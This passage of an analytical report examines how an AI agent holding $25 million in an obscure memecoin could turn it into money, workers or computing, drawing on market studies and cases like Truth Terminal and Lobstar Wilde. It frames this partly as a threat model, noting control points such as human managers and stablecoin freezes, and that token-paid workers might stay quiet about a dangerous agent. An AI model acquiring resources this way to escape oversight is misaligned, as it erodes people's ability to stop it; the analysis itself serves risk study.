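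Announcing a large sale can reduce its effect on the price. Hyperliquid has a built-in tool that splits an order into small trades every 30 seconds and publishes its total size and duration at the start. Barone and Lillo compared 465,000 of these announced orders with 4.3 million that traders had split up themselves without revealing their plans. Announced orders moved the price by about 0.09 percentage points less than similar unannounced ones, and their lasting effect was about 0.05 points smaller. Other traders also posted more offers to take the opposite side while the announced orders were running, probably because someone with secret information wouldn't advertise an order, so they were less afraid of dealing with someone who did.

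This is some of the best evidence that a visible seller doesn't always cause a panic, but it may not help the agent much. Traders chose whether to announce, so those with nothing to hide may have announced more often. The advantage of announcing was also concentrated in short orders. Among orders that spanned less than 0.3% of a day's trading, hidden ones typically had more than five times the impact of announced ones. Among orders that spanned 3% or more, there was almost no difference, and an agent selling all day would be in that group.

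An announced order also has a stated size and end, while a wallet shows only how much its owner could sell. The agent could publish a schedule of 100,000 tokens a day, but buyers would have to believe that it wouldn't sell faster. A typical announced order on Hyperliquid was worth about $9,100, and traders didn't have to wonder about a $25 million reserve after it was completed.

### From deep markets to small tokens

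The stock studies cover markets with many independent buyers. Small companies did no worse than large ones in Bucci and colleagues' data, which is mildly encouraging, but even the small ones were in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest US-listed companies. Zarinelli and colleagues used the same index partly to exclude very illiquid shares. A memecoin has no earnings, and many of its holders may watch the same wallet and social media accounts. If they all lose confidence together, there will be no buyers to push the price back up.

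The MtGox data avoid some of these problems, but they come from a period when Bitcoin was attracting new users quickly, while the agent might be selling into a market that people are leaving. Bitcoin's daily trading also exceeded $100 million by the end of 2013, ten times the volume in the agent's example.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how prices recover after large sales of small tokens, either on order books or in liquidity pools. The nearest work, *A Sea of Coins* (Naviglio, Tarantelli and Lillo, 2025), examines other dangers in trading new tokens on the second version of Uniswap. It found that much of the money in these markets was stuck in honeypots, which are tokens that people can buy but can't sell again. It also found many sandwich attacks, in which someone spots a pending trade and places one trade just before it and another just after, at the first trader's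 expense. These attacks were more profitable in pools with little money. An agent that sells through such a pool every day could lose money to sandwich attacks each time, even if the price recovered fully overnight.

Data are scarcest for the sales that are largest relative to the market, because a stock trader's order rarely makes up more than 20% to 30% of trading while it is running. Some traders on MtGox made up a much larger share, and when one order accounted for nearly all the trading, its effect on the price was far larger than usual. An agent's sales could also come to make up nearly all the trading in its token, even if it sold no faster, if everyone else stopped trading.

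## What AI-linked treasuries have raised by selling tokens

Research on large sales of small tokens is scarce, but there has been at least one such sale from an AI-linked wallet. In January 2025, the managers of Truth Terminal's wallet sold 15 million units of the memecoin Fartcoin, worth more than $20 million at market prices, to a single private buyer. This is the closest real case to the agent with $25 million in tokens. At first sight it supports the skeptics, because the managers turned an illiquid holding into money without selling everything or crashing the price.

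### How strangers filled the wallet

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that researcher Andy Ayrey built on the open model Llama 70b and trained further on conversations with a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes its autonomy as limited to posting on X. *Truth Terminal*, a forum post that reconstructs the events, says that the investor Marc Andreessen gave the chatbot $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024. That October, strangers created a memecoin, Goatseus Maximus or GOAT, in response to its posts. They got a wallet address from the chatbot and sent nearly 2 million tokens there, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*. Less than two weeks later, GOAT's market capitalization was over $800 million.

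People promoting new tokens could then advertise them by sending some to Truth Terminal, since traders watching the wallet would see the names. Blockworks counted more than 300 tokens in the wallet, most with no real value. Fans also found an old chat log in the chatbot's training material that outlined a token called SCOOP, whose founder would keep half the supply. Someone created SCOOP and sent the founder's share to Truth Terminal. The gift was worth over $7 million on paper one morning and $4.4 million later that day. A wallet that holds half of a token's supply has few potential buyers, since many holders of the other half also hope to sell.

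Truth Terminal acquired its Fartcoin in much the same way. The chatbot came up with the idea, other people made the token, and early buyers sent part of the supply to its wallet, Squiffs reported in *Fartcoin is the Latest Truth Terminal Memecoin to Soar*. The holding was worth about $40,000 at first and later reached $25 million, according to CoinGape's *Truth Terminal's Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings*.

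Truth Terminal didn't earn any of this by trading, and couldn't even sign a transaction. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes Ayrey saying that the wallet "is managed by me", and he promised to leave its tokens alone until he had set up a transparent way to make decisions about them.

### The private sale

By January 2025 Ayrey had set up a foundation to hold the wallets, and he and a finance committee were discussing how to manage the tokens without disturbing their markets. They accepted an anonymous offer for some of the Fartcoin and completed the sale on January 21, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. The buyer agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* quotes Ayrey's condition that the tokens be "held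 responsibly".

None of the press reports gives the price the buyer paid. Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, reports a sale of 15 million tokens and a market price of $1.45 two days later, which values the tokens at about $21.8 million. Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, gives a total of $25 million, or $1.67 a token. The two reports are probably consistent, because Amaral also reports a 13% price fall, which would take $1.67 down to $1.45.

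Both totals are market value, however, and the proceeds were probably lower. Buyers who promise not to resell quickly risk a fall in the price, and they normally want a discount in return. Discounts on large private sales can be huge. In Fortune's *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount* (2024), a customer of the bankrupt exchange FTX claims that the exchange's SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, sold for 67% below the market price. (The customer calls the purchase a two-year investment, so the buyers probably couldn't resell at once.) Truth Terminal's 15 million Fartcoin, which cost the wallet nothing, would still have brought in about $7.2 million at a 67% discount, and $19.6 million at a 10% discount.

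Fartcoin fell on January 23 after reports of the sale appeared, by 13% according to Amaral and by just over 16% according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025). Some of the fall might have happened anyway, since the wider crypto market was also falling that day and Fartcoin had once dropped 22% in 24 hours while Truth Terminal still held all its tokens. But if buyers get scared when a famous holder sells, we would expect a fall right after the news.

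Truth Terminal had already sold the 15 million tokens in the private deal, so when the price fell it lost money only on the Fartcoin it kept. Vasileva says this was "5.1B" tokens worth $7.41 million, but at $1.45 each it must have been 5.1 million. A drop from $1.67 to $1.45 would have reduced their value by about $1.1 million.

### What the money could buy, and what was left

Ayrey said the foundation could now afford to hire a team, give grants and buy equipment such as GPUs, the chips that run AI models. He also planned to support infrastructure for Truth Terminal's "self-improvement" and eventually make it autonomous. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that he wanted Truth Terminal to become a "sovereign, independent entity" that same year. The agent in the opening example also wants to pay for people and computers.

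But the foundation spent part of the proceeds on GOAT, a memecoin that is no easier to pay bills with than Fartcoin. GOAT rose 16% in a day. Around the same time, a large holder swapped 902,374 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT, and Vasileva says many people suspected a connection to Truth Terminal. At the GOAT price CoinGape quotes, the tokens received were worth about $970,000, or 19% less. The difference may be price impact, or the two prices may come from different times of day.

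After the Fartcoin sale, the treasury still held more than 500 kinds of token, worth $43 million at market prices. Over $25 million of this apparently came from a single gift of 90,000 BORI tokens. Vasileva writes that the foundation couldn't readily sell the gifts "without essentially killing the projects". The high paper value also created a legal problem, because lawyers had to find a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with an enormous tax bill. If a tax authority had charged him on $43 million, he could have owed more than the tokens would ever sell for.

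The most recent public estimate of Truth Terminal's assets is $17,485 on November 30, 2025, from Yu, Zhao and Sui's *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026). That would be a loss of 99.96% in ten months, but the figure may not include all of Truth Terminal's wallets, since the study found no public addresses for checking its trades.

Fartcoin stayed fairly easy to sell for some months. In April 2025 another large holder sold 4 million tokens for about $5 million, according to Arkham's *FARTCOIN Whale Sells $5M of FARTCOIN* (2025). Arkham's figures imply that the price was about $1.17 around the time of the sale and $1.10 afterwards. Truth Terminal could probably have sold its other 5.1 million tokens that spring for several million dollars.

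### The tokens and the treasuries behind them

Few AI-linked projects have had assets on this scale. Yu and colleagues started with more than 1,900 crypto projects that a market-data site had tagged as AI and found 1,035 that ran on open blockchains, had investment as their main purpose and advertised their use of AI. They chose ten of these for a closer survey, favoring large projects of different types. Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled money, and Yu and colleagues couldn't confirm that those three traded without a person approving the transactions. The researchers separately analyzed the gains and losses of 11 treasuries on the Solana blockchain and of 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens.

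The tokens fell 88% to 99% from their highs, with an average fall of 93%. SOL fell 54% from peak to trough over the study period, so the general decline in crypto prices explains only part of the drop.

The study also compares the peak market capitalization of ten projects' tokens with the peak value of their treasuries. Six of the ten are included here to show the range. The ratios were calculated by dividing the study's figures.

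| Project | Token's peak market capitalization | Treasury's peak value | Ratio | Main treasury holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | $2.717 billion | $22.96 million | 118 | degenai, fxn, ai16z |
| Aiccelerate DAO | $275 million | $171,956 | 1,599 | SOL, bAInance, Ropirito |
| Vader AI | $142.6 million | $27,470 | 5,193 | ether, USDC, VIRTUAL |
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,112 | VIRTUAL, ether, cbBTC |
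| TOPKEK | $2.3 million | $1.45 million | 1.6 | SOL, Kolwaii, CRISPR |
| kotopia | $1.1 million | $1.07 million | 1.0 | SOL, USDC, koto |

Yu and colleagues write that Vader AI and Axelrod both exceeded 10,000, but by their own numbers Vader AI reached only about 5,200. This error hardly affects their argument. It matters more that the two peaks usually fell on different dates, with the treasury peaking days or weeks after the token. The true ratio was therefore at least as high as the one in the table on the day the token peaked, and lower by the time the treasury peaked.

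As with GOAT, the ai16z token's $2.7 billion belonged to its holders. The trading project behind it, later renamed ElizaOS, could spend only from its own treasury of at most $23 million. The largest profit any single wallet made on the token was $158.2 million, nearly seven times as much. The ten projects' peak treasury values add up to about $27 million, less than 1% of their tokens' combined peak market capitalization. Five of the ten treasuries never reached $200,000.

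An agent can own some of its own token. Truth Terminal had around 0.5% of all GOAT in January 2025, which would have been worth only $5 million even at GOAT's earlier market capitalization of $1 billion. An agent that launched a token and kept most of the supply would look far richer, but it would have the same trouble finding buyers as the owner of half of SCOOP.

The $23 million in ai16z's treasury wasn't all spendable either, because its largest holdings were two small tokens and ai16z itself. Every project in the study had at least one token with a market capitalization below $10 million among its top holdings, and Yu and colleagues warn that trades in such tokens move the price. Some of the treasuries apparently also held each other's tokens. Aiccelerate DAO owned bAInance, and bAInance Labs owned kotopia. Because most of these tokens peaked within the same few weeks, a treasury full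 of them would lose value at the same time as its own token. Vader AI, Axelrod and Ribbita held mostly ether and other well-known assets, but they were the three smallest treasuries, never holding more than $28,000 each. By the end of November 2025, the ai16z treasury was down to $138,957, or 0.6% of its peak.

### Why the reported profits aren't cash

The study's most encouraging figure for an agent is the 11 treasuries' combined profit, which was still $34.3 million at the last count in February 2026, while the people who had held the tokens had collectively lost $191.7 million. That profit is not the same as the amount AI-linked projects raised by selling tokens.

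The method Yu and colleagues used can't show how much money treasuries raised by selling tokens. They had no record of each trade, so they worked from daily balances and counted any fall in a wallet's tokens as a sale at that day's median price. Suppose a treasury receives 1 million tokens at $0.50 and moves them to another wallet it owns when the price is $1.50. The method counts a $1 million profit, though nobody has paid anything. It also ignores the effect of the treasury's own sales on the price, and the total includes unsold tokens at their latest market price.

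The method treats gifts as purchases, which causes an error in the other direction. If strangers send a wallet $5 million worth of a token that then becomes worthless, the wallet appears to have lost $5 million. That may be why Truth Terminal's treasury shows a loss in the study, even though most of its tokens were free. Yu and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell transfers and gifts from trades. Their study is good evidence of how small and illiquid these treasuries were, but it doesn't show how many dollars any of them received.

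All three researchers have ties to the crypto industry. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, which invests in it, and Zhao is affiliated with Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain. They also interviewed the teams behind ElizaOS and Virtuals, two of the main platforms for building such agents. If anything, these ties make the study's unflattering numbers more believable. They don't add credibility to its conclusion that the losses are signs of an immature market and don't show that the basic model is flawed, because an investor in the industry would hope for that conclusion.

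### A larger sale by a human organization

The World Foundation supports the digital identity project once known as Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to prove that they are human. No AI agent runs the foundation, but it funds some of its work by selling a volatile token, WLD, and has published more about its sales than Truth Terminal has. In March 2026 a subsidiary sold about 239 million WLD to four private buyers for $65 million, an average of $0.2719 each, according to The Defiant's *World Foundation Completes $65 Million Worldcoin Token Sale* (2026). The money was for research, operations and making the iris scanners.

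These buyers seem to have demanded far less than a 67% discount. *World Foundation Closes $65 Million in WLD Token Sales Through OTC Transactions* (Miller, 2026) gives a market price of about $0.27 on March 28, down 13.5% over the week. The price a week earlier must have been about $0.31, so the average discount was between zero and 13%, depending on when the parties agreed their prices. That is a good result for the seller, particularly as buyers of $25 million of the tokens couldn't resell them for six months.

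The foundation lost far more by selling late. WLD peaked at about $11.82 in March 2024, according to Fintech News Singapore. At that price, 239 million tokens would have had a market value of $2.8 billion, though the foundation could never have sold that many without lowering the price. An earlier private sale to venture investors is a fairer comparison. It raised $135 million at about $1.13 a token, so the 2026 sale raised half as much money from twice as many tokens.

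As with Fartcoin, the price fell after the announcement. WLD dropped to a record low of $0.24, according to ForkLog's *WLD Hits Record Low Following World Foundation's $65 Million Token Sale*, about 12% below the average price in the sale. Miller reports that the foundation sold another 117 million WLD worth about $39 million, but Fintech News Singapore describes only a transfer of that many tokens.

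### What the sales depended on

Truth Terminal and the World Foundation both raised millions of dollars from volatile tokens without having to sell all of them, so an agent may be able to spend such wealth. But both sold in large private blocks, so their sales are weak evidence about selling a small amount on the open market every day.

Truth Terminal's Fartcoin sale was also very well timed. It took place 12 days after ai16z's token peaked on January 9, 2025, and most AI-linked tokens then collapsed by the middle of the year. A 93% fall over six months is about 1.5% a day, which is faster than the decline that wiped out most of the patient seller's paper wealth in the earlier example. An agent that started gradually selling a typical AI-linked token in January would have done badly, although Fartcoin held up better than most.

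A buyer also approached Truth Terminal and was willing to take 15 million tokens at once, which most owners of obscure tokens can't expect. The World Foundation found four buyers for its WLD, but that token already had serious investors. One of them, the listed company Eightco Holdings, owned 277 million WLD, more than the foundation sold. A token that began as a joke may have no such investor, and if it does, that investor may want to know who the seller is.

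People did all the work in both cases. Ayrey and his committee negotiated the Fartcoin sale, and a foundation with a human council held the wallets. Truth Terminal could not have sold the tokens if Ayrey had refused. Human control is a safeguard, but it depends on what the people want. Ayrey sold the tokens partly to pay for Truth Terminal's development, and he hoped to give it more independence. An agent with dangerous goals would need only one person willing to do the same for it, and that person might not know its goals.

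## Whether workers and compute sellers accept tokens

Ayrey's foundation had to find a private buyer before it could spend its Fartcoin. An agent can skip this step by paying tokens directly to programmers and server owners who accept them for work or computing time. If enough of them do so at close to the market price, the agent can spend its holding without selling any of it.

### What suppliers do with the tokens

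Workers and compute sellers have bills to pay, and landlords and power companies rarely accept memecoins. Even popular tokens can present this problem. Fortune (2022) reported that GiveCrypto, a charity created by the exchange Coinbase, gave people around $100 each in ether, and the man who ran the program locally had to work out how they could exchange it for Congolese francs.

If the agent pays its suppliers 100,000 tokens a day and they sell them the same day, the price falls about as much as if the agent had sold the tokens itself. The agent may gain a little if buyers see the sellers as ordinary workers who need cash, but buyers can still see the tokens leaving the agent's wallet.

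Paying in tokens helps more if some suppliers keep them. If they keep 40%, only 60,000 tokens a day reach the market, and under the square-root formula the price impact of a day's sales drops from 1% to about 0.77%. A supplier who keeps tokens has in effect bought them with labor, but this adds no demand if the supplier is a fan who would otherwise have bought the same tokens with cash. Suppliers can also decide to sell later, most likely when the price is already falling.

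Some suppliers might spend the tokens, for example if the programmer hires a designer who also accepts them. This mostly delays the sale. If each token passes between suppliers for 30 days before someone sells it, suppliers sell nothing for the first 30 days and accumulate 3 million tokens. After that, they sell 100,000 tokens a day, as they would have if they had sold each token immediately. The tokens would have to circulate for 250 days for the agent to pay out its whole holding before the first sale.

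A supplier might also overestimate how much the tokens will sell for. A supplier who accepts 500,000 tokens as $500,000, then sells them all into the agent's $1 million pool, gets about $333,000. The agent has received full value for its tokens, but that supplier probably won't accept them at that value again.

### How large a discount a careful supplier would want

A supplier who understands the market will ask for extra tokens. A programmer who wants $10,000 for a job needs about 10,100 tokens if she sells them straight into the pool, because her own sale lowers the price slightly. If she agrees to a fixed number of tokens and gets them a month later, after the price has fallen 1% a day, she needs about 13,500. She can avoid that risk by setting her fee in dollars and converting it to tokens on payday, but then the agent has to hand over more tokens as the price falls.

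The agent could ask her to hold the tokens for a while, much as Truth Terminal's buyer promised not to disturb the market. She would want a discount in return. One way to estimate it, which appraisers also use for shares that their owners can't yet sell, is to work out the cost of insuring the tokens against a fall in price. With no interest and no trend in the price, the standard option formula gives

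cost per dollar of tokens = 2N(σ√T/2) − 1

where σ is the daily volatility, T is the wait in days, and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a token that moves 10% a day, insurance for 30 days costs about 22 cents per dollar. The programmer would therefore want about 12,750 tokens for her $10,000 job. For a wait of 180 days, the insurance costs about 50 cents and she would want almost 20,000 tokens.

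If she could buy this insurance, these numbers would be upper limits, because she would also keep any gain from a rise in the price. But probably nobody would sell her insurance on a small token, so a cautious programmer might want an even larger discount. One who expects the token to rise sharply might want no discount. Discounts in private sales also vary widely, from at most about 13% for the World Foundation's WLD to the 67% claimed for FTX's SOL.

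At a 22% discount, the agent's $25 million in tokens would buy about $19.6 million of work. The square-root formula gave $22.4 million for an orderly sale, so paying careful people in tokens they must wait to sell costs more than selling the tokens and paying in dollars.

Start-up employees often take part of their pay in shares they can't easily sell, hoping for a large gain. But they usually get a salary as well, and they can see what the company does. An agent that pays only in tokens would need workers who believe in its token and can afford to wait for their money.

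### Lobstar Wilde's gifts and payments

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde was giving people small amounts of its own memecoin when it accidentally gave one of them all it had. The recipient sold at once, and the sale is a rare record of how much cash a recipient can get for a large payment in a small token.

SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* recounts how Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent with a framework called OpenClaw. On February 20 he announced that he had given it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL to turn into $1 million. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR and sent the agent 5% of the supply. The agent also received fees whenever people traded the token. It posted on X and often sent a little LOBSTAR to people who asked for help, usually with an insult.

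Two days later, a user called treasure David asked for 4 SOL to treat his uncle, who he said had caught tetanus from a lobster. Lobstar Wilde meant to send him about $300 worth of LOBSTAR but sent its whole holding, about 53 million tokens.

SolanaFloor values the tokens at about $441,000 at the time of the transfer, while ForkLog and the agent's own post give $250,000. The higher figure may come from a later price, since ForkLog says the tokens had risen to $440,000 by the time it published. The recipient sold within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, or 16% of the lower valuation and 9% of the higher one. A pool with about $45,000 on its dollar side would produce that result under the pool formula. However, SolanaFloor says only that he "reportedly" sold the full amount. If he kept some of the tokens, he got a better price for the rest than these percentages suggest.

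If he had supplied $441,000 worth of servers in exchange for the tokens, he would have lost about $400,000 in 15 minutes, and no supplier would accept those terms again after such a loss.

He would have done far better by waiting. Within 24 hours LOBSTAR had a market capitalization of roughly $13 million, so his 5% would have been worth about $650,000. That was only around 1.5% of the token's trading volume, which was about $42 million. Some of that volume may have been wash trading, but a seller who spread the sale over the day would probably have received several hundred thousand dollars. This is good evidence for selling patiently, but the price rose because the mistake made the token famous. The recipient had to decide whether to hold a memecoin that was at most a few days old.

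The case is weaker evidence that an agent can pay with illiquid tokens. Pash says a software crash had wiped the agent's memory of its 5% allocation. After the restart, by his account, it bought a small amount of LOBSTAR to send to treasure David, checked its balance, and mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase. An X user quoted by ForkLog instead blamed a misread number, which would have turned 52,439 tokens into 52.439 million. If Pash is right, the agent was spending liquid money on LOBSTAR to give away. That would support the token's price, but it wouldn't turn an illiquid holding into goods or services.

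After accidentally giving away its entire token holding, the agent kept paying people in tokens. It asked users to write a poem, visit a landmark or throw a stone into a river, and sent tokens worth about $500 to some who posted proof. These tokens must have come from new purchases, fees or gifts. The tasks were easy and fun, so people's willingness to do them is weak evidence that a programmer would work for a month for tokens of uncertain value.

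By the end of the weekend, trading fees and renewed interest had reportedly raised the value of the agent's wallet to more than $300,000. An agent can therefore earn money from a popular token without selling its own holding, as Trump does with his memecoin. If people trade $42 million of a token in a day, a 0.5% fee brings in $210,000. But the fees last only as long as people keep trading, and a drop in trading would also reduce the proceeds of a slow sale.

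### The currencies agents use to hire people

Two unrelated agents, both named Luna, have hired people. The first is a virtual pop idol on the crypto platform Virtuals Protocol. Four Pillars describes a campaign in which it sent its own token, LUNA, to followers who put a wallet address in their X profiles. As in the Lobstar Wilde case, the followers did almost nothing to earn the tokens.

For more useful work, the agent apparently paid prices set in dollars. *Annual salary of $365,000, Story Protocol hired an AI Agent* (Ismay, 2024) reports that the agent bought images from another agent, STIX, at $1 each and paid a $500 prize in a graffiti challenge. According to AMBCrypto, it paid STIX 0.261 VIRTUAL for image generation. If that bought one image at $1, each VIRTUAL was worth about $3.83. VIRTUAL is the platform's own token and many of its users need it, so the fact that STIX accepted VIRTUAL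 doesn't show that it would have taken LUNA.

LUNA trades mostly against VIRTUAL, according to Solana Compass' *Luna*, so an agent that holds LUNA can't sell it directly for dollars in its main market either. The agent would have to sell LUNA for VIRTUAL and then VIRTUAL for dollars, each time paying fees and lowering the price of the token it sells.

Luna has also worked for pay. In December 2024, the blockchain company Story Protocol hired it to write two posts a day for a week. Although a crypto company was hiring a crypto agent, the two sides agreed on payment in a stablecoin, at 500 USDC per post. Luna said in When Shift Happens' *I interviewed Luna* (2025) that it had earned $7,000 for the week, which matches the agreed rate. The widely quoted salary of $365,000 is that rate extended over a full year.

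Luna's other claims need more caution. In the same interview, it put its net worth at about $1.2 million, while Solana Compass gives $1.2 million as its monthly income from fan tips. These claims can't both be reliable, and Luna is a poor source on its own finances because it is a chatbot playing a pop star.

The second Luna has managed Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, since April 2026. The startup Andon Labs gave it $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. blooloop's *Andon Market* says the agent posted job listings because it knew the shop needed human staff. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, the agent said it used Stripe for payments, Square for the shop's kiosk and Gusto for human resources, all ordinary business services.

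The agent chose the staff, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the two full-time workers have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Andon Labs also had to sign the lease, and Moneywise adds that its staff still approve significant purchases. Besides dollars, an agent with $25 million in tokens and no such company behind it would need someone to sign contracts and run a payroll, or it would have to rely on freelancers.

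Freelance platforms for agents also tend to use stablecoins. On Claw Earn, a marketplace run by AI Agent Store, a worker received 9 USDC for writing and posting five social media comments. The site invites AI agents to do such jobs, so the worker may have been one.

A worker who accepts tokens might still be more valuable to a dangerous agent than one who wants dollars. A worker who keeps the tokens loses money if the agent's activities become public and the price collapses, which gives them a reason to stay quiet. Paying in tokens may therefore be worthwhile for the agent even if workers accept them only at a large discount.

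### Payments between programs

Agents also buy data and computing services directly from other software. The most widely used system for this is x402, a payment standard that Coinbase launched in May 2025. A program requests data or a service from a website, and the site returns a price. The program signs a payment, and a third company, called a facilitator, submits it to the blockchain and covers the transaction fee.

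An agent can spend a token through the x402 payment standard only if the seller accepts that token. x402's *Networks & Token Support* explains that the standard works with every token that follows the usual format on Ethereum and similar blockchains. But a seller who enters a price such as "$0.01" is paid in the default stablecoin, which is USDC on the most popular networks. To accept another token, the seller has to name it and set an exact amount, and presumably has to change that amount whenever the token's price moves.

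Few sellers seem to accept tokens other than the stablecoin USDC. Coin Insider's *Crypto Rails Become AI Agents’ Payment Layer* cites a study by the crypto firm Keyrock, which found that agents made more than $73 million in payments between May 2025 and April 2026, 98.6% of them in USDC. In August 2026, the head of Circle put USDC's share of x402 payments at 99.3%, according to TheCoinrise Media's *Circle CEO Says USDC Handles 99.3% of x402 AI Agent Payments* (2026). Circle issues USDC and benefits from a high figure, but the academic paper *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) also describes x402 payments as generally small, frequent and in USDC.

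If Keyrock's 98.6% is a share of the payments' value, agents spent only about $1 million in a year in all other currencies combined, and some of that was probably in other stablecoins. An agent with $25 million of an obscure token could have made all of those payments itself with about 4% of its holding.

Even the dollar totals may greatly overstate how much agents buy. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase. Because facilitators cover the transaction fees, people can pay themselves millions of times at almost no cost. In November 2025, three wallets did so about 27 million times.

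Ling and colleagues traced where the money came from and where it went. In one case, someone put $10,000 into a network of 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient. The recipient sent 98% of the money back to the funder. Provably circular payments, the equivalent of wash trading, made up 54% of the total value. In these, a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group.

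Other counts differ in what they include. TFTC reports Coinbase's own total from April 2026, and Dune gives a total from blockchain records. Visa commissioned a count that leaves out identified wash trading and tests.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keyrock, in Coin Insider | All agent payments, May 2025 to April 2026 | Over $73 million |
| Coinbase, in TFTC | x402 payments up to April 2026 | $50 million |
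| Ling and colleagues | x402 payments on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million |
| Dune | x402 payments in USDC since launch | About $35 million |
| Ling and colleagues | The part of their total that isn't provably fictitious | $20.3 million |
| Visa | x402 payments up to April 21, 2026, without identified wash trading and tests | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | The part of their total that demonstrably reached a named, apparently independent service | $187,861 |

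The last row is a lower limit because the public catalog that Ling and colleagues used may omit many real services. Their study counts only payments in USDC, so it can't show USDC's share of all payments. Visa's article gives the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals of $15.0 million and 109.6 million payments give an average of about 14 cents.

By any of these estimates, the market is small compared with what the agent wants to spend. Dune puts recent x402 volume at $30,000 to $50,000 a day, so an agent spending $100,000 a day would buy at least twice as much as everyone else combined, and it might not find enough to buy. Ling and colleagues found about 25,000 services advertised on Base, but the payments for them went to only 811 addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

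The newer Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, processed only about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa. It can also handle payments in ordinary money.

None of this limits an agent that already has USDC, because it can send USDC without using x402 to any supplier who accepts it. But because suppliers prefer USDC, an agent with an obscure token will usually have to sell it on the market for USDC first. This makes the agent easier to stop, because Circle can freeze the proceeds. Marino and Juels count this among the remaining ways to control such agents.

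### Renting computers

The largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, bill in ordinary currencies. An agent could still reach them through a reseller who takes tokens, sells them immediately and pays the cloud company by card. If the reseller gets about $90,900 from the pool for 100,000 tokens and charges a 5% markup, the agent receives about $86,600 of computing. The agent would do better to sell the tokens itself, unless it can't open an account.

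Several smaller marketplaces that let people rent out their own machines have issued tokens. Akash has AKT, Render has RENDER and io.net has IO. A marketplace that accepts its own token doesn't help an agent that holds a different one. An agent with 25 million units of a memecoin would first have to exchange them for AKT to pay with that token on Akash. If the memecoin's pool held $1 million worth of AKT instead of USDC, selling 100,000 units of the memecoin would bring in $90,900 worth of AKT, the same value the agent would have received in USDC.

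An agent that already owns a lot of AKT is in a better position, because it can pay directly wherever machine owners accept the token. But the owners will probably sell much of what they earn to cover electricity and other bills. Ordinary customers buy AKT in order to pay, so their purchases offset these sales and the price suffers little. An agent that pays from an existing holding makes no such purchases, so the owners' sales will tend to lower the price.

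A marketplace can also sell computing time only on the machines its members have connected, which limits an agent that needs more than those machines can supply.

A supplier's automatic pricing software could give an agent a better deal than a careful human supplier would. x402 software from the crypto company Fireblocks can accept tokens other than stablecoins. The operator has to add each token, and the software then values it at either a dollar or its current market price. The market price doesn't reflect how much a large sale would lower it.

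Suppose a computing company accepts the agent's token at the quoted price of $1. If the agent pays 1,000 tokens, the company loses about 0.1% when it sells them into the pool, and may never notice. It loses about 5% on a payment of 50,000 tokens and about a third on 500,000. The agent gets the full market value each time, at the company's expense. This works only with sellers who choose to accept the token, and a company that sells large amounts of computing would probably limit such payments or sell the tokens before delivering the service. The agent could try to avoid a limit by making many small purchases from different sellers, but they would all sell into the same pool and push the price down.

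## What happened to holders who borrowed against their tokens

An agent whose suppliers all want USDC can get it without selling its tokens if someone will lend against them. Michael Egorov, who founded the crypto exchange Curve, borrowed about $100 million this way. World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, borrowed about $75 million. Both pledged tokens that they couldn't have sold quickly at close to the market price. Egorov eventually lost most of his collateral in forced sales, while World Liberty repaid its loan. Both had months to use at least part of the money they borrowed.

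### How a token-backed loan works

Both borrowers used lending platforms that run on a blockchain. Depositors put stablecoins into a shared pool to earn interest. A borrower locks up tokens as collateral and can withdraw stablecoins worth up to a set fraction of the collateral's market value. Software processes the loans automatically, generally without an identity check, so an AI agent could apply as easily as a person.

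The software keeps checking the loan against the collateral. On Dolomite, the platform that World Liberty used, WLFI collateral must be worth about 1.5 times the loan, according to The Block's *WLFI plunges to record low as Trump-backed project props up loan* (2026). That is a maximum loan-to-value ratio of 67%. Suppose the agent pledges all 25 million of its tokens on these terms, at $1 each, and borrows $5 million. The forced sale starts when the collateral is worth $7.5 million, at a price of 30 cents. If the price falls 1% a day, that takes about 120 days, and the agent can spend the $5 million on the first of them. A $10 million loan would reach its threshold at 60 cents, after about 51 days. (Interest would bring both dates forward a little.)

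The platform relies on outside traders, called liquidators, to carry out the forced sale. Kaiko's *CRV, Aave, and the Art of Liquidation* (2023) explains that liquidators repay part of the loan and receive some of the collateral at a discount, usually 4% to 10%. They do this only if they expect a profit, and they usually resell the tokens immediately.

Platforms also cap how much of each token they accept, as The Straits Times' *The Trump family's crypto empire just took a $650m hit* describes. If the cap for the agent's token were 1 million, the agent couldn't pledge its other 24 million. The pool can lend only the cash that depositors have put in. As it runs low, the interest rate rises, and depositors may have to wait for someone to repay before they can withdraw.

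### How much a careful lender would advance

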